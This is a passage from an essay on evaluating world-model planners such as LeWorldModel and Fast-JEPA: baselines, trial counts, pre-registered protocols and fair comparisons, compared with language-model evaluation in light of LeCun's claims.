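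Either of two changes would fix this, though better predictions alone would not. If the planner predicted all 20 steps, its prediction would show the correct route ending at the handle. If it scored the number of steps still needed instead of the distance, the correct route would have 15 steps left after the first five, while a hand at the partition would still need 20 or more.

The control doesn't show that the learned predictions are good enough. On eight of the tasks, with subgoals 20 steps ahead, lengthening the simulator's rollouts from 5 to 20 steps raised success from 3.8% to 55.0%. The same change raised the learned model's success only from 16.9% to 36.9%. Prediction errors may explain some of the remaining gap, since they matter more once the planner looks far enough ahead.

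The learned model did better than the perfect simulator with five-step rollouts, at 16.9% against 3.8%. This was possible because one planner scored plans by the distance between representations, and the other by the physical distance of the hand and object from their target positions. A planner with a better score can evidently beat one with better predictions. The cleanest evidence is therefore the drop from 92% to 41%, where only the distance of the subgoal changed.

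Distances between representations have a weakness of their own. Zhao and colleagues point out that in a representation with many dimensions, distant states can all seem about equally far from the goal. The Gaussian process from the theorem about LeJEPA shows why. If a representation has 192 dimensions, and each has a correlation of 0.95 from one step to the next, the typical distance between two states n steps apart is

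√(2 × 192 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)).

This gives 9.3 for 5 steps, 18.8 for 50 and 19.5 for 100, with random variation of about 1 at the longer distances. A planner can easily tell whether a state is 5 or 50 steps from the goal, but it will often confuse 50 steps with 100. The value 0.95 is only an example. Dual-WM tries to avoid this problem by judging distant goals in a second representation, trained on longer jumps in time.

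A planner can also search too hard. *WARP-JEPA* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of planning with the same world models in Push-T. One searched for the actions with the best predicted score, where lower is better, and reached 16.9. The other stayed closer to actions from recorded demonstrations and reached 73.7. Yet the first succeeded in 42% of attempts and the second in 48%. Li and colleagues suspect that the harder search found actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Running the same search in the simulator instead would test this suspicion, because the simulator has no such errors.

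A low predicted cost therefore doesn't show that a method succeeds at the task, and neither does accurate prediction. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) found that LeWorldModel's prediction errors were spread over much the same range in successful and failed attempts at Push-T.

### Changes the training did not cover

*stable-worldmodel* describes a software platform that lets researchers test many world models under the same conditions and change one feature of a task at a time, such as a colour, a size or a starting speed. LeCun co-authored both this paper and LeWorldModel, so the unfavourable results can't be attributed to hostility.

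LeWorldModel reached 94% in Push-T when the starting positions and goals came from an expert's runs. When they came from random movements instead, it reached 50.8%, although the block and the background looked the same. Changing one more feature lowered this to between 6% and 32%:

| Change to Push-T | LeWorldModel's success |
|---|---|
| None | 50.8% |
| Position of the target mark | 32% |
| Shape of the pusher | 26% |
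| Size of the block | 20% |
| Colour of the pusher | 12% |
| Colour of the background | 6% |

Changing the background colour doesn't affect how the block moves, so, like random names in a formal planning task, it should make no difference to a system that understands the problem. LeWorldModel still did well on backgrounds near white or green, but its performance collapsed on strong red, blue or purple. Maes and colleagues suggest that it relies more on particular colour contrasts than on the geometry of the task.

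The choice of baseline matters in such tests. In February, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) listed DINO-WM's success rate in Push-T as 94% without changes and 4% to 20% with them, which suggested that a new colour severely reduced the model's ability to plan. The May paper repeats all 13 of the lower figures but explains that they come from random-movement runs, where DINO-WM succeeded in 20% of attempts even without changes. Measured against that 20%, a new colour for the pusher lowered its success rate by about two percentage points, not the 76 implied by the 94% baseline. Most of the apparent drop came from the different starting positions and goals.

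Conditions can also change during a task. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DynaGoal, a benchmark that tests planners under such changes. In its Shift tasks, the target drifts or jumps to a new place, or a doorway keeps moving. LeWorldModel's average success rate fell from 82.4% on four ordinary tasks to 1.75% on the Shift versions. The rate for Fast-JEPA, the team's own planner, fell from 96.5% to 73.8%.

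These drops measure more than the ability to adapt, because the Shift tasks also have stricter rules for success. In Push-T, the block has to stay on target for the last 25 steps. The simulated world also keeps moving while the planner computes. LeWorldModel takes about 0.75 seconds to plan, and a step in one of the tasks lasts 0.04 seconds, so about 19 steps pass before the new plan is ready. Meanwhile, the robot follows its old plan or repeats its last action.

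A robot in a kitchen has to act in time, so it is reasonable to count the delay. But testing whether a model understands moving targets requires separating its understanding from its speed. Zhang and colleagues did this in a further test that imposed the same delay on every method. Fast-JEPA still did best on three of the four tasks at every delay, including zero, so its lead doesn't come only from speed. Because the team designed both the benchmark and the winning method, and chose the deadlines for another part of the benchmark, another group should repeat the comparison.

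### Enough trials

Researchers often test world models on only 50 tasks. Suppose one method solves 48 of them and another solves 45. The gap is 6 percentage points, but its standard error is

√(0.96 × 0.04/50 + 0.90 × 0.10/50) ≈ 0.051,

or about 5 points. Two equally good methods would often differ by that much through luck.

The number of trials each method needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

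where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For rates of 96% and 90%, n is about 280. Smaller differences need far more trials. In *stable-worldmodel*, LeWorldModel scored 94% in Push-T and DINO-WM 92%, on 50 trials each. Establishing a true difference of that size would take about 2,550 trials per method.

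Testing both methods on the same tasks can reduce this number, because only the tasks where their results differ then count. When Alrasheed and colleagues compared 30-step with five-step rollouts using equal compute, the longer rollouts succeeded in 57 attempts where the shorter ones failed, and the reverse happened in only five. Chance would almost never produce such a split. But in the example with 50 tasks, even the most favourable pairing, in which the better method solved every task the other did and three more, would not be convincing. A three-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance one time in four.

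Testing one trained model on thousands of tasks does not show how much of its score is due to luck in training. A second copy, trained on the same data from a different random start, may do better or worse. Zhang and colleagues trained each model three times and gave each copy 100 attempts per task. Most comparisons by Alrasheed and colleagues used a single training run, so the large differences they found, such as 92% against 41%, are more reliable than the small ones between encoders.

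### A protocol fixed in advance

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from different tests. Maes and colleagues compared two teams' code for a simple navigation task called Two-Room and counted 81 deletions, 86 additions and 18 other changes. They also noted that DINO-WM's original tests in Push-T had no step limit, whereas their own stopped at 50 steps. LeWorldModel's success rate in Push-T with the goal 25 steps away is 94% in *stable-worldmodel* and about 91% in *Fast-JEPA*, but Zhao and colleagues put the goal 50 steps away and reported 56%. None of these figures is wrong, but a company could cite whichever suited it.

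Physics-IQ tests whether a model can predict how a filmed physical event continues. The benchmark requires four runs, but the score for the world model Odyssey-3 comes from a single run with best-of-eight selection.

Selecting the best of several runs can raise a score considerably. If a model's runs average 60 points with a standard deviation of 2, the best of eight will average about 63. If a task is passed or failed and the model passes half the time, at least one of eight attempts will succeed 99.6% of the time. Selection is fair if the system itself chooses among its eight predictions without having seen the answer, and the developers count the computation used for all eight. Choosing after comparing the predictions with the answer is unfair because it uses information that a robot would not have.

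Developers can also fit settings to the test cases without meaning to. Zhang and colleagues tried 32 search settings and plotted the best success rate for each time limit, using the same test cases to choose the settings and report the results. They acknowledge that the plot describes those cases and doesn't independently confirm that the settings are best. To support a stronger claim, a developer should choose the settings on one set of tasks and report results on another.

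A protocol should state the distance to the goal, the source of the starting positions, the number of runs, the step limit and any rule for selecting results. Publishing it before the test prevents the developer from choosing these details after seeing which ones give the best score.

### Strong rivals at equal cost

A planner should also beat systems that don't plan. One such system is a robot policy, a neural network that maps what the robot sees directly to an action without comparing possible futures. *stable-worldmodel* includes a policy that imitates an expert. This policy scored 84% at moving a cube, against LeWorldModel's 72%, but LeWorldModel scored 94% on Push-T, against the policy's 75%.

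*Fast-JEPA* compares its method with GC-IDM, which chooses actions directly without a search. GC-IDM averaged 96.3% on the four ordinary tasks and Fast-JEPA averaged 96.5%, so these tasks evidently show little about what a search adds. On the Shift tasks, however, GC-IDM reached 13.8% and Fast-JEPA reached 73.8%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much Fast-JEPA's success depends on its search. A learned proposer, which uses the world model as it runs, generates an action sequence, and the search then compares alternatives to that sequence. Removing the comparison lowered success on the ordinary tasks only from 96.3% to 93.8%, while removing the proposer lowered it to 68.2%. Success on these tasks therefore depends more on proposing good actions than on comparing alternatives.

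A world model can also help a policy. Alrasheed and colleagues combined V-JEPA 2.1 with π0, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The policy generated eight action sequences, and the world model selected the one whose predicted result was closest to a subgoal. This raised success on the 16 tasks from 65% to 77%. The size of the 12-point gain is uncertain, since resampling the tasks gives a range of 4 to 22 points.

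The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the world model was given subgoals from an expert's run and the policy wasn't. The subgoals can't fully explain the gap, since an untrained world model with the same subgoals did worse than the policy alone. But a policy trained to use the subgoals might have narrowed the gap.

Competing methods therefore need equal information as well as equal computation. Computation can affect the results considerably. The 30-step rollouts succeeded 52% of the time with six times the computation, but 47% with the same amount. Running time also matters. Li and colleagues found that search took about 97% of the running time on their longer tasks. Replacing most of the search with learned proposals made those tasks 10 to 19 times faster.

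The right comparison depends on the task. If someone can write down the rules, the new method has to compete with a classical planner. If the task has a simulator, the method should be compared with a language-model agent that can write a control program, test it in the simulator and correct it, much as Astra did in the maze game. That agent should get the same cameras, simulator access and time as the world model. Beating a language model that has to answer at once, without tools, would be weak evidence that the new method is better than the systems people use.

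### New tasks, real robots and outside checks

Alrasheed and colleagues also tried eight Meta-World tasks that neither the world model nor the policy had trained on. Four were close variants of training tasks, such as closing a tap instead of opening it. The other four (football, basketball, hammering and pulling a lever) involved new objects or movements.

| Method | Training tasks | Close variants | New objects or movements |
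|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 79.2% | 25.0% | 2.5% |
| World model with expert subgoals | 82.3% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The result on close variants favours the world model, because a model that has learned how objects move can use that knowledge to reach a different goal. However, it did so with an expert's subgoals. On the new tasks, it succeeded in only eight of 80 attempts (10%) even with those subgoals, so the method transferred to small changes but hardly at all to larger ones.

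These tests were simulated, but the researchers also used recordings of a real robot arm to check whether the models ranked the recorded actions above random ones. The predictors they had trained themselves could do this over a range of zero to five recorded steps. Meta's released version of V-JEPA 2 for robots ranked the recorded actions higher one step ahead but was close to chance at ten steps. The arm differed from the one in V-JEPA 2's training data, and the model never controlled it. The test is better evidence about transfer to a new robot than about performance on a familiar one, and it can't replace trials in which a robot handles objects.

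Outsiders found many of LeWorldModel's weaknesses because they could run it themselves. Zhang and colleagues also confirmed one of its strengths when copies they trained got about 91% in Push-T. Commercial world models are harder to check because the companies that build them are secretive, as TechCrunch reported in September 2026. A company's own video of a demonstration doesn't show how many attempts failed. The company can have good reasons to protect its methods, but an outside laboratory could choose tasks and test the robot on them without seeing the code or the weights.

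The results above come from tests of ideas that LeCun has promoted and in some cases helped develop. None comes from his company, AMI Labs, so they don't show how well its systems plan.

### The same tests for language models

Critics and defenders of language models should apply these standards to both kinds of system:

| Claim | Required test | World models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
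| It plans far ahead | Success at several distances, with subgoals the system finds itself | Five-step rollouts guide actions five to ten steps ahead | Some valid formal plans of over 200 steps, but fewer successes on longer office tasks |
| Better predictions would fix its failures | The same planner with a perfect model | With five-step rollouts, even a perfect simulator fell from 92% to 41% | Strong results when a task states every rule, weaker ones when facts are hidden |
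| It has learned more than appearances | One change at a time, against the right baseline | LeWorldModel fell from 51% to between 6% and 32% | Random names cost Gemini 3.1 Pro 6% of its successes and GPT-5 a quarter |
| It beats a rival | Enough trials and several trained copies | 94% against 92% on 50 trials is undecided | 245 against 234 of 360 tasks is undecided |
| It deserves its score | A protocol fixed in advance | Odyssey-3 used one run with best-of-eight selection, not four runs | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness |
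| It is the best tool for the job | Strong rivals with equal information, time and computation | A method without search matched Fast-JEPA on ordinary tasks | Level with classical planners on formal tasks, at a much higher computing cost |
| It is general | New tasks, physical use and outside replication | 10% on new tasks, even with expert subgoals | Near-perfect scores on hidden games, but uneven transfer from code to other subjects |

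Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234, a difference of 3.1 percentage points with a standard error of about 3.5. By the formula above, confirming a real difference of that size would take about 3,700 tasks for each system, or fewer with a good paired design. Many claims that one language model has overtaken another are based on gaps no larger than this.

Researchers could also run a perfect-model control on a language-model agent by letting it use a simulator to check what a proposed action would do before taking it. If this turned most of the agent's failures into successes, it had been choosing bad actions because it predicted their effects poorly. If it made little difference, the failures would have other causes, such as forgetting a condition or not asking the user a question. The agent should get only a few of these checks, because with many it could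 find a plan in the simulator by trial and error.

Language-model companies are also secretive, particularly about training data, which makes it hard to tell whether a task is new to the model. This is easier to check for a world model trained on public recordings, because anyone can examine them.

### Results for and against LeCun

LeCun argues that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions well enough to reach human-level intelligence, and that JEPA-style world models offer a better way to plan. These claims need separate evidence. Both kinds of system might fail in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a failure by one doesn't show that the other works.

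The strongest support for his case for world models would be a robot that reaches goals hundreds of steps away in rooms it has never seen, using subgoals it worked out itself. The robot would have to outperform a good robot policy and a language-model agent given the same cameras, robot arm and time. Its lead should also disappear when researchers replace its world model with an untrained one, because otherwise some other part of the system might explain the lead.

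His criticism of language models would gain support if agents kept failing at physical tasks and giving them a simulator's answers fixed most of those failures. That would show that the ability they lack is prediction, as he claims.

The criticism would be much weaker if language-model agents could do unfamiliar physical tasks, including ones with irreversible steps, about as well as untrained people. Developers should finish the models before anyone designs the tasks, so that the models can't be trained specially for them. Evidence that a simulator's answers hardly help the agents would also count against LeCun's explanation, even if the agents still failed. His alternative would look weaker if world models still needed subgoals from an expert after several more years of larger models and more data.

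Other results are much less relevant to the dispute than their publicity suggests. Success on formal planning tasks doesn't count against LeCun's argument about sensory data, because that argument concerns settings where nobody has written down the rules. A realistic video from a world model doesn't show that a robot can use the model to choose actions.

Some future systems may fit neither side's description. A developer could add robot recordings to a language model's training data and teach the same network to predict what each action will do. If such a system planned well in a kitchen, LeCun would have been right that planning there needs a world model, and his opponents that a language model can acquire one. The two sides would have to agree beforehand whether such a system counts as a language model.
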